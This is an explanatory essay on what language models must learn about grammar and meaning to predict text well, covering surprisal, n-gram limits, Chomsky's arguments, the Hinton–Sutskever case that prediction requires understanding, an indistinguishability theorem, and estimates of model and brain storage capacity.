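# What language models must know about language to predict text, and how to test it

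## How language models predict text and what counts as linguistic knowledge

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Companies build these models by training a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Nobody gives the network a grammar book or labels the nouns and verbs for it, yet it learns to write grammatical prose. Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that predicting text well requires knowledge of grammar, and perhaps of meaning. Others suspect that a large enough store of patterns is sufficient without either.

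### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The next word may well be "all" but is very unlikely to be "wasn't". In a simplified case with a four-word vocabulary, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot generates its answer to a question the same way, one word at a time.

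Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German sentence, including three in "Energieinhalt" (energy content). The network computes a score, which can be any number, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the four probabilities above.

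Training needs a measure of how badly a prediction went. That measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the text goes on with "all", the surprisal is about 1.2 bits; if it goes on with "that", about 3.6. Over a text of T predictions, Jurafsky and Martin define the quantity to reduce as the average

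$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

where $w_{t+1}$ is the true next token. After each batch of text an algorithm called gradient descent nudges every adjustable number in the direction that lowers L. Subjects, verbs and truth appear nowhere in the formula. If a network ends up with a rule of grammar, it does so because the rule made the text less surprising.

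Companies then train the model further on instructions with good answers, human preferences and problems with checkable solutions. Linguists often prefer to study base models, which haven't gone through these later stages. In *What can language models tell us about language?*, a lecture to fellow linguists, Futrell (2026) restricts himself to base models, where possible open ones small enough to run on a laptop. This allows clean experiments, but the results may not hold for a commercial system thousands of times larger.

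A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens; the largest models now have many trillions of parameters. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, a layer can use any earlier token in the text to do this. These vectors are the model's representations. Words with related meanings tend to get similar vectors, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup". The representations are different for every text, even though the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

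### Counting words, and where the counts run out

An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, predicts the next word by counting. It keeps a table of short word sequences and looks up how often each word followed the previous one, two or three words. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3.

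Longer contexts should give better predictions, but most long strings occur too rarely to give reliable counts. Estimating how likely "blue" is after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" would require many copies of that string, and even the whole web does not contain enough. Pairs of words can be too rare as well. Jurafsky and Martin picked eight words that go well together, such as "want", "eat", "Chinese" and "food", from a collection of 9,332 restaurant queries, and half of the 64 possible pairs never occurred in it.

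Geoffrey Hinton uses the phrase "fish and chips" to explain how neural networks differ from old autocomplete. In a talk reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024), he said that old autocomplete offered "chips" after "fish and" because the three words had so often occurred together, whereas a neural network turns the words into features and predicts from those. *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) illustrates the advantage with a network that read text letter by letter. The ending "ing" is likely after both "fix" and "break", and a table of counts has to record the two facts separately. If the network's vectors for "fix" and "break" share a component that marks a possible verb stem, one learned link from that component raises the probability of "ing" after both. The same link works for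 a new verb that the network has never seen with "ing", so the network can give a sensible probability to a sequence that is absent from its training text.

### Agreement, gaps and phrases

Subject–verb agreement is the simplest of three pieces of grammar that recur in research on language models. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it. Replacing "are" with "is" makes the sentence ungrammatical, which linguists mark with an asterisk: "\*The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Two sentences that differ in one such respect form a minimal pair. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that an n-gram model needs sequences of at least five words to get the agreement right in this example, and that an experimenter can always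 put more words between the subject and the verb.

A learner that has seen only short sentences such as "the keys are rusty" could infer either of two rules for verb agreement. The linear rule matches the verb to the nearest noun before it, while the hierarchical rule matches it to the main noun of the subject phrase. The rules predict different verb forms only when another noun comes between the main noun and the verb, and English follows the hierarchical rule. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to choose one of two rules that fit the data equally well.

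The hierarchy is the grouping of words into phrases. *Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957) describes it with rules that rewrite a sentence as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, a verb phrase as a verb followed by a noun phrase, and so on down to the words. In "the man hit the ball", "hit the ball" is a phrase because its words all come from a single verb phrase. "Man hit" is not a phrase, even though the two words are adjacent.

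Phrases can contain phrases of the same kind, so two words that depend on each other can be any distance apart. "If" requires a later "then", and "either" a later "or". A whole sentence can come between the two words of each pair, and that sentence can contain its own "either" and "or". Chomsky argued from such cases that no device with a finite number of internal states, producing words from left to right, can generate all and only the grammatical sentences of English. N-gram models are devices of this kind. The argument assumes that nesting has no limit. Chomsky granted that a finite device could list the sentences if nesting had a fixed limit, but he thought the list would be too complicated to explain anything.

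The third phenomenon is the filler–gap dependency. In "I know what the librarian placed \_\_ on the shelf", a reader understands "what" as the thing placed, as if it stood in the empty position after the verb. "What" is the filler and the empty position is the gap. The two can be far apart, but a filler outside certain phrases, which linguists call islands, cannot be linked to a gap inside them. "\*I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed \_\_ on the shelf" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside the "after" clause, which is an island, and "what" is outside it. A speaker who knows the dependency knows both where gaps can go and where they can't.

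### Competence and performance

People who know these rules still break them. In sentences like the one about the keys, people produce the right verb form 85% of the time, according to a figure that Futrell and Mahowald cite. The usual explanation is that speakers know the agreement rule but sometimes fail to apply it. This draws on a distinction Chomsky made in the mid-1960s, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, which is the use of that knowledge in concrete situations, where memory limits, distraction and changes of plan interfere.

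A sentence can also follow the rules of English and still be almost unreadable, as in "The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend." Chomsky called such sentences grammatical but unacceptable, and attributed the difficulty to the limits of memory, which nested clauses soon exhaust. He also warned that speakers' own statements about their knowledge of their language may be wrong. A grammar describes that knowledge, most of which is beyond their awareness.

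Given the distinction between competence and performance, a single mistake or correct sentence does not prove whether a language model has linguistic knowledge. The probabilities a model assigns are performance, so they are only indirect evidence of competence.

### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky's best-known argument against statistical models rests on two strings of words:

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

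(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise (1) as grammatical and (2) as ungrammatical. They read (1) with normal sentence intonation and (2) as a list of unrelated words, and they find (1) much easier to remember. Chomsky assumed, plausibly for 1957, that no part of either string had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would treat both as equally remote from the language. Since speakers can still tell them apart, he concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically likely". He made the same point with "I saw a fragile \_\_". Speakers who have never heard "whale" or "of" in that position still know immediately that "whale" fits and "of" does not.

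The weak step in Chomsky's argument is the inference that sequences that have never occurred must be equally remote from English. This is true for a table of raw counts, but not for a model that estimates the probability of new sequences from something more general than the exact words, such as the tendency of English adjectives to come before nouns. Chomsky partly recognized this. In a footnote he allowed that there might be a richer link between statistics and syntax, but he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws. He thought counting sequences of word classes would not work, because speakers accept a longer run of adjectives before "house" than any they have encountered.

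In a 2023 Language Log post, *Furious sleeping continues*, the linguist Mark Liberman argues that fairly old-fashioned statistics had already refuted the claim about the two sentences by the late 1990s. The original pair no longer works as a test because (1) is all over the internet, so Futrell uses a new one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the same words in reverse order about 2⁻⁹³, which makes the grammatical order eight times as likely. This pair shows that a statistical model need not treat two unseen strings alike, though it proves little about what a model knows of syntax in general.

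Another part of Chomsky's argument has held up much better. He predicted that if strings were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be mixed throughout the list, and they are. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. Probability depends on word frequency, length and plausibility as well as grammar. To isolate the effect of grammar, researchers have to compare sentences that are alike in everything else, so they use minimal pairs.

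### From consistent street forests to fluent prose

Chomsky's criticism prevailed for a long time. According to Jurafsky and Martin, approaches based on explicit symbols and rules dominated the field from about 1965 to the early 1990s. Counting word sequences came back into use through speech recognition, where a group at IBM developed n-gram models and coined the term "language model". Neural networks took longer to become established. The network in Hinton's first attempt at predicting words, in 1985, had about 1,000 weights (connection strengths, which make up most of a network's parameters) and 100 training examples.

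The state of the art in 2011 was a network by Sutskever and colleagues, which had 4.9 million parameters and trained for five days on about 100 million characters of text. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and later produced "consistent street forests". This sample was the most intriguing of fewer than ten. Nearly all the words are English and many of the phrases are coherent, but the sentences are not.

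Still, the network did some things that were out of reach for models that count character sequences. It closed brackets and quotation marks about 30 characters after opening them, which an n-gram model could do only by counting 31-character sequences. It also treated a citation to an invented author, "(ABC et al", differently from the same string without the bracket, though neither string could have been in its training text. The three researchers guessed that with billions of connections, "brute force alone" might take the method much further.

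Few linguists expected that. Futrell and Mahowald recall a 2015 review which still held that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "\*How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in grammatical structure. A year later, the first experiments found rudimentary subject–verb agreement in a neural network. The transformer followed in 2017, and models grew. Llama 3.1 405B has about 80,000 times as many parameters as the network of 2011. Today's models write pages of grammatical text.

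### Three questions about a fluent model

Fluency alone does not show what a model has learned. Saying that a model "knows English" can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

Whether a model behaves as if it knew a rule depends only on its output. Its probabilities should follow the rule over many sentences, especially those where a cruder rule would give the wrong answer. A model can otherwise score well by following the cruder rule. Futrell and Mahowald note that a simple n-gram model, which doesn't represent phrases, does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs.

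Two networks might give identical probabilities even if one relies on thousands of special cases and the other on a general record of whether the subject is plural. To find out whether a model holds the general rule, researchers have to look inside it. They can train a small classifier to detect from the model's internal representation whether the subject is singular or plural, or they can change the representation and see whether the predicted verb changes too. In an open model, they can inspect every weight and activation, whereas no one has such complete access to a brain.

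Another question is whether the model understands what is said. People can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical even though it makes no sense. Similarly, a model might put every verb in its correct form and still be wrong about what a sentence implies or what it is about. Good results on the other two questions would therefore not answer this one.

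## The argument that good prediction requires understanding

Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever argue that predicting the next word well requires understanding. Both worked on the 2011 network that produced "consistent street forests", and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Many people instead conclude that a language model can't understand anything because it only predicts the next word. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls this a confusion of levels. He argues that a person is a predictor of the next sensation on the same level that a model is a next-token predictor.

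### The last page of a detective novel

Hinton gave a reporter his version of the argument: "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said." The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes the remark in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*. If Hinton is right, training a system to predict really well forces it to understand, whether or not its trainers intended that.

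Hinton offered a riddle as evidence in a CBS News interview, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. A system that had only learned to associate wanting white rooms with white paint would have told him to repaint both.

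In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming at the time that people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into the machine. Hinton's tiny language model of 1985 worked without that. According to the abstract of his 2025 talk, the *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (University of Bristol), the model used its errors in predicting the next word to learn features for each word and how those features should interact. It stored no sentences but could correctly complete some it had never seen.

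In the talk that Buntz reported, Hinton went further and said that predicting the next word from such features *is* understanding. That definition makes the argument too easy, because even the 1985 model, with its 1,000 weights, would count as understanding language, however well it predicted. Wright gives a more useful definition in an earlier essay, *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power*. He asks whether a model has the functional equivalent of understanding, meaning internal patterns that correspond to concepts, and leaves aside whether it has any experience of understanding. In this sense, a model understands that a subject is plural, or that a character is lying, if something inside the model varies with that fact and affects its predictions.

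In his version of the argument, Sutskever calls text a projection of the world, because people with beliefs, hopes and plans write it in response to their situations. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, contains his best-known example. In a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues, the detective gathers everyone together on the last page and begins a sentence with "the name of the criminal is". A reader who has learned only the style of such novels can tell that a name comes next, but giving the right name a high probability requires having followed the clues. Talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever granted that predicting text is statistics, but held that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them.

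He also had evidence from an experiment. Before the transformer existed, OpenAI trained a small recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a memory forward, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons came to track whether the review was favourable. Angry customers choose different words from happy ones, so tracking the mood improves predictions throughout a review.

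### Predicting a writer

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them. The model sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough.

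Ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing up their results only have to report what happened, while a predictor has to foresee it. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with one run through its layers per token. People make mistakes without effort, but a predictor has to anticipate which mistake they will make. In Yudkowsky's last example, someone makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", which anybody can do. A mind that gave "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words would have to know an enormous amount about the speaker.

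Readers of the post objected that its title is about what GPTs are, while its argument is only about the task they train on. One pointed out that a task's difficulty depends on how well it has to be done. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than being a person, but predicting it moderately well may not be. Yudkowsky accepted the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to solve the task completely. The post's argument removes a supposed limit on what prediction can teach, but it doesn't establish how capable any particular model becomes. Yudkowsky assumes that GPT will fail at the large primes.

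### A better predictor is a better compressor

Sutskever's talk of compression has an exact meaning. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few binary digits as possible. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The slice that belongs to the actual first token is then divided among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. The final slice is as wide as the product of all the probabilities, which is the probability of the whole text. Naming a number inside a slice of width $2^{-24}$ takes about 24 binary digits. The receiver runs the same model, draws the same slices and reads off the tokens. This method is arithmetic coding, and apart from a digit or two at the end, the length of the code is

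$$-\log_2 p(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the surprisals, so training that lowers the average surprisal also shortens the code.

Two imaginary models predict the word after "The keys" in the sentence "The keys are rusty." Both assign a total probability of 1/4 to "is" and "are". Model A divides it equally between the two words, and Model B assigns all of it to "are".

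| Token | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| keys | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/1024 | 10 |
| are | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| rusty | 1/256 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 25 | | 24 |

At eight bits per character the sentence takes up 152 bits, so both models compress it well. Model B needs one bit less because it matches the verb to its subject. But it could not encode the ungrammatical "The keys is rusty." at all, because it gives "is" a probability of zero after "The keys". A model should therefore give every possible token a probability above zero.

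Training can improve prediction only up to a limit. Cao and Vempala (2025) state as a lemma in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that the average code length of a text equals the entropy of the source plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and the model. The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The divergence is the number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities are wrong, and training can reduce only this part.

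The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports a talk in which Sutskever took the idea to its extreme. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data, whose length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, and he argued that large networks approximate this compressor. For example, the ten digits are about equally common in pi, so a code based only on their frequencies needs 3.3 bits per digit, or 3.3 million bits for a million digits. A program of a few thousand bits can compute all of them, so the best compression of the digits describes how to generate them. But no general method can find the shortest program for every dataset, and few people would expect gradient descent to discover a formula for pi from its digits.

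### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case made by Hinton and Sutskever comes to something like this:

1. Training changes a model in whatever direction lowers its average surprisal.
2. What comes next in a text depends on grammar, on meaning and on the events behind the text, so a model that tracks these can reach a lower average than one that doesn't.
3. No collection of shallower regularities gets the average equally low.
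4. Actual models get it so low that they must be tracking these things.

The conclusion is that actual models understand text, in the functional sense. The premise that training lowers surprisal is close to a description of gradient descent, though it applies strictly only to base models. There is also little doubt that grammar and meaning affect the next word, and Model B saved its bit by tracking one piece of grammar. The other two premises are more doubtful. One of Gelman's readers complained that Hinton asserts, without giving a reason, that understanding is the only way to predict well.

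### What agreement is worth

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that one token in fifty requires a choice between a singular and a plural verb form. A model that has not learned agreement gives each form a probability of 1/2, so its loss on that choice is 1 bit. A model that is right 98.7% of the time, and whose probabilities match that success rate, has an average loss of only 0.1 bits. The reduction is 0.9 bits at each of these tokens, but averaged over all tokens it is 0.9/50 = 0.018 bits per token, which is hard to notice in a total loss of a few bits per token.

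Over a trillion tokens, though, the saving adds up to 18 billion bits, or more than two gigabytes. A grammar book can state the agreement rule in a few thousand bits, so the rule saves millions of times more bits than it takes to state. Gradient descent can learn the rule without adding up savings over the whole training text, because a batch of a million tokens contains 20,000 choices between singular and plural, and most of them push the parameters towards the same rule.

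In Sutskever's example, a model has to predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective novel. If ten suspects are equally likely, the loss on the name is 3.3 bits, and for a reader who is 90% sure of the right one it is 0.15 bits. The difference is larger than the saving on any verb, but it comes once in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it averages about 0.00003 bits per token. Training therefore gives a model very little reason to identify the culprit for its own sake. Sutskever could fairly answer that keeping track of what each character knows and wants also helps predict many other words in the book.

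The harder problem is that a cruder rule may provide most of the improvement in prediction. Suppose that the linear rule, which uses the nearest noun, gives the right form 95% of the time. A model that follows this rule and assigns probabilities to match needs about 0.29 bits per choice. It therefore saves 0.71 of the 0.9 bits without representing phrases. Learning the hierarchical rule would save the other 0.19 bits per choice, which still comes to 3.7 billion bits over a trillion tokens.

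So learning the real rule also lowers the prediction loss, if the network can represent the rule and gradient descent can find it. But patches for particular cases can achieve some of the same reduction. For example, a model might learn to skip a noun that follows "of" or "to the", and a network with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for a great many such patches. Whether it learns the patches or the rule depends on its inductive bias as well as on the text.

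### Jogging and running

Gelman objects to Hinton from his own experience. When somebody describes a problem in a research meeting, he talks about something similar he has thought about before. His answers are fluent and often useful, but he considers them a kind of autocomplete. Occasionally he has to stop and reason step by step, which feels different to him, like running after jogging. If a person can talk well for most of a meeting without really thinking, a chatbot's good answers don't prove that it understands.

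His colleague Bob Carpenter replied in the comments that even in easy conversation, speakers must keep track of who did what to whom, or they couldn't use pronouns sensibly. He also brought up the psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that people turn chains of reasoning into quick associations through practice. On this view, Gelman can free-associate about statistics because he has spent years working things out slowly.

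Another reader, Chris, thought Hinton was talking about the training objective. He argued that some words can only be predicted well with careful thought, so a model that is bad at careful thought will have a higher loss on them. Gelman agreed that better prediction requires going beyond surface statistics to facts about the world, but denied that this amounts to understanding. He added that nobody could be "really good" at predicting the next word, because too many different words are possible.

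Chris is right about the objective, but a model can neglect the words that require thought and still be fluent, so Gelman's warning about fluency still holds. That warning applies less to grammar. When Gelman speaks in a meeting without thinking hard, he presumably still makes his verbs agree with their subjects, so his shallow mode includes a great deal of linguistic knowledge but not deliberate reasoning.

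The same comments contain a counterpart to Hinton's riddle about paint. In a well-known puzzle, someone must work out which of three switches controls a lamp in another room, and the trick is to feel whether the bulb is warm. A reader gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, a version with two switches, which needs no trick. It described the warm-bulb trick anyway. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the example illustrates a general risk. Most texts that begin like the puzzle continue with the warm bulb, so a model can achieve low average surprisal by habitually predicting it.

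Human performance also fits poorly with the idea that prediction measures understanding. Fong (2025), in *Generative AI vs. Generative Linguistics*, notes that language models predict the next token better than humans do. If predictive accuracy measured understanding, models would already understand text better than humans do. Some of their advantage must come from something other than understanding, and an obvious candidate is exact knowledge of word frequencies and stock phrases.

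### What an imperfect predictor must get right

A perfect predictor would give every text its true probability, so no statistical test of its output could find an error in grammar or sense that the source didn't also make. This doesn't carry over directly to a nearly perfect model. With the numbers above, a model could come within 0.02 bits per token of the ideal without having learned anything about agreement.

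Cao and Vempala prove that something does carry over. They define a distinguisher as a yes-or-no test that looks at the real beginning of a document and the next *k* tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. It outputs 1 if it finds a fault, such as unbalanced brackets, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over documents and positions. The model is ε-indistinguishable from the training text if no test up to a certain size has an advantage greater than ε. A model that predicts each word from the previous two fails badly by this standard, because a test that looks at four or more tokens easily picks out its output.

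The theorem concerns recurrent networks and holds for any window *k*, tolerance ε, and maximum size and running time for the tests. With a probability of at least 0.9, training networks of just two sizes to minimise next-token loss produces one that is ε-indistinguishable to every recurrent-network test within those limits. The network's size grows only polynomially with *k*, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and it doesn't depend on document length.

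The proof turns any successful test into a better predictor. If a test has an advantage α, a slightly larger network can run it on every possible continuation and lower the probability of those that fail by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ before rescaling. Cao and Vempala show that, for a suitable choice of blocks, this reduces the next-token loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. For an advantage of 0.1 and a window of ten tokens, that is about 0.0004 bits per token. If the best network of one size is almost as good as the best network of the next size up, then no test with a large advantage can exist, because the larger network could have used it to do better. This conclusion holds even if nobody knows what the tests are. Because the loss can't fall below zero, large improvements can happen only a limited number of times, so a size picked at random from a wide enough range is unlikely to come just before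 one.

The theorem supports Hinton and Sutskever's argument. It shows that an ideally trained network learns more than local patterns, even though it predicts one token at a time. If a small network can check a rule of grammar within the window, the model must break that rule as often as the training text does, to within ε.

The assumptions are strong, however. Training has to find the best network of a given size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, and the theorem gives no bound on how much text this takes. The network may also need computing time that grows exponentially with the window. Cao and Vempala explain why with an example like Yudkowsky's. A small test can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but a model completing "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" has to find them, and it will fail when the numbers are long enough.

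The tolerance also applies to an average, so it can hide errors in rare grammatical cases. In the invented figures above, the nearest noun is misleading in 5% of agreement choices, or one token in a thousand. A window of ten tokens includes such a case at most 1% of the time. A model that got every one of them wrong would give a test an advantage of no more than about 0.01, so a guarantee with ε = 0.05 would still hold.

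The theorem also doesn't determine what the network is like inside, because it defines indistinguishability entirely by output. The improved network in the proof goes through every possible continuation of *k* tokens and reweights them according to a test, which is nothing like a grammar that builds sentences out of phrases. A trained network could work either way, or in some other way, with the same loss.

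## How models compare with the human brain in size, learning data and sentence processing

Hinton thinks that language models may learn better than people. In a CBS News interview, he estimated that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Since a chatbot still knows far more than any person, he concluded that it probably has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". He told OPB, an American public broadcaster, that chatbots have a hundredth of a human's storage capacity, by which he meant connections, but thousands of times more common-sense knowledge.

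Multiplied together, these ratios mean that a model holds hundreds of thousands of times as much knowledge per connection as a brain, assuming that a connection is the same unit of storage in both.

### Parameters and synapses

Computers often store a parameter as 16 binary digits, or bits. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another, changes in strength as a person learns. *Thoughts on Thinking*, Heffernan's essay on the brain as a data centre, cites measurements by Bartol and colleagues, who inferred at least 26 distinguishable strengths for synapses in the rat hippocampus. Representing 26 strengths takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per synapse. Like the parameter's 16 bits, this figure describes the range of possible settings. It does not measure how much learned information the synapse holds.

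A transformer also applies the same parameters to every token in a text, while each synapse works only at its own location in the brain. To recognise the same shape in two parts of the visual field, a brain needs separate connections for each part, at least in the early stages of vision. Many of the brain's synapses also control movement or process smells, which chatbots don't have to do.

Memory tests give a very different estimate of how much the brain stores than synapse counts do. The psychologist Thomas Landauer, cited in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), calculated how much people must have stored to perform as they do in such tests. His estimates converged on about a billion bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Other researchers have disputed his method, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.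 Still, if he was even roughly right, Hinton is correct that models store much more testable knowledge per connection than the brain does.

Hinton's comparison measures knowledge per connection. A model can do better on that measure just by training on more text, so the comparison doesn't show that models have a better way of learning. A 30-year-old has lived for just under a billion seconds, so the brain has about 100,000 synapses for each second of experience and little need to store knowledge compactly. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 37 tokens for every parameter. It had far more data to learn from than a person does, and far less room to store what it learned.

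Hinton's figure of a trillion also dates from 2023. The largest models have grown since then, but the makers of leading models generally keep their parameter counts secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) presents a way to estimate a closed model's size from the factual questions it answers correctly. The sizes of open models are public. Kimi K2, for example, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 32 billion of them for each token.

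### How much a parameter can store

To measure a model's storage capacity, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a string 704 bits. No rule can shorten the code for such a string, so any saving must come from memory. For N strings, the number of bits that a model has memorised is

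$$704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to string $i$. The sum is the length of the arithmetic code for all the strings.

As the number of strings grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. Across all the models, the limit was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average memorised per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

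Other experiments give lower figures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times. Reducing each parameter to 8 binary digits did not lower the capacity, but reducing it to 4 lowered the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They also tested models that, like Kimi K2, use only some of their parameters for each token. Such a model used under 9% of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model had only 1.3 times its total capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter.

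Capacity thus depends on what a model has to store and how long it trains. Morris and colleagues measured it in models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. For a rough calculation, 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter is a reasonable range.

### An adult's English in bits

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. For each kind of knowledge, they estimated how much learning it reduces a learner's uncertainty, measured in bits. They intended the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

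| Knowledge | Basis of the best guess | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds, 15 bits each | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words, 10 bits each | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words, 300 bits each | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 words, 2 bits each | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Syntax | choice among possible sentence structures | 697 | 134–1,394 |
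| Total | | 12,481,447 | 794,318–40,762,894 |

The figure for word frequency comes from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. The figure for meanings is much less certain. It comes from treating a meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions and allowing one bit for each dimension. The low estimate assumes that children already have all 40,000 concepts and only need to learn which word goes with each one.

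The total is about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings make up 96% of it, and syntax makes up less than 0.01%.

An open model with 8 billion parameters can store 6.4 billion bits even at the lowest rate of 0.8 bits per parameter. That is about 500 times Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for everything an adult knows about English, and over 150 times their highest estimate. At that rate, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, could store almost eight times their best guess.

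The figure of 697 bits for syntax should be treated with some caution, because it counts only the bits needed to pick out the right structures from a set of possible ones. That is enough for a learner who already has phrases, subjects and verbs to choose among. A network that starts from random weights also has to develop a way to detect the subject and keep track of whether it is singular or plural until the verb. Nobody believes that Hinton's 1985 network, with its 1,000 weights, had room for all of English syntax, yet the same arithmetic implies that it did.

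A more generous estimate of the space grammar needs leads to the same conclusion. A 2,000-page reference grammar, with 3,000 characters per page and eight bits per character, takes up 48 million bits uncompressed. This is less than 1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity at the lowest rate. The model would also need to be able to apply the rules in the book, but it would have more than 99% of its capacity left for that. If a model of this size gets grammar wrong, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

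### Fifteen trillion tokens in eight billion numbers

Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. If even a very good predictor had two bits of surprisal per token, the unpredictable part of the text would amount to 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times what the model can store. So the model can't be a copy of its training text, and most of what it stores has to help predict many different passages.

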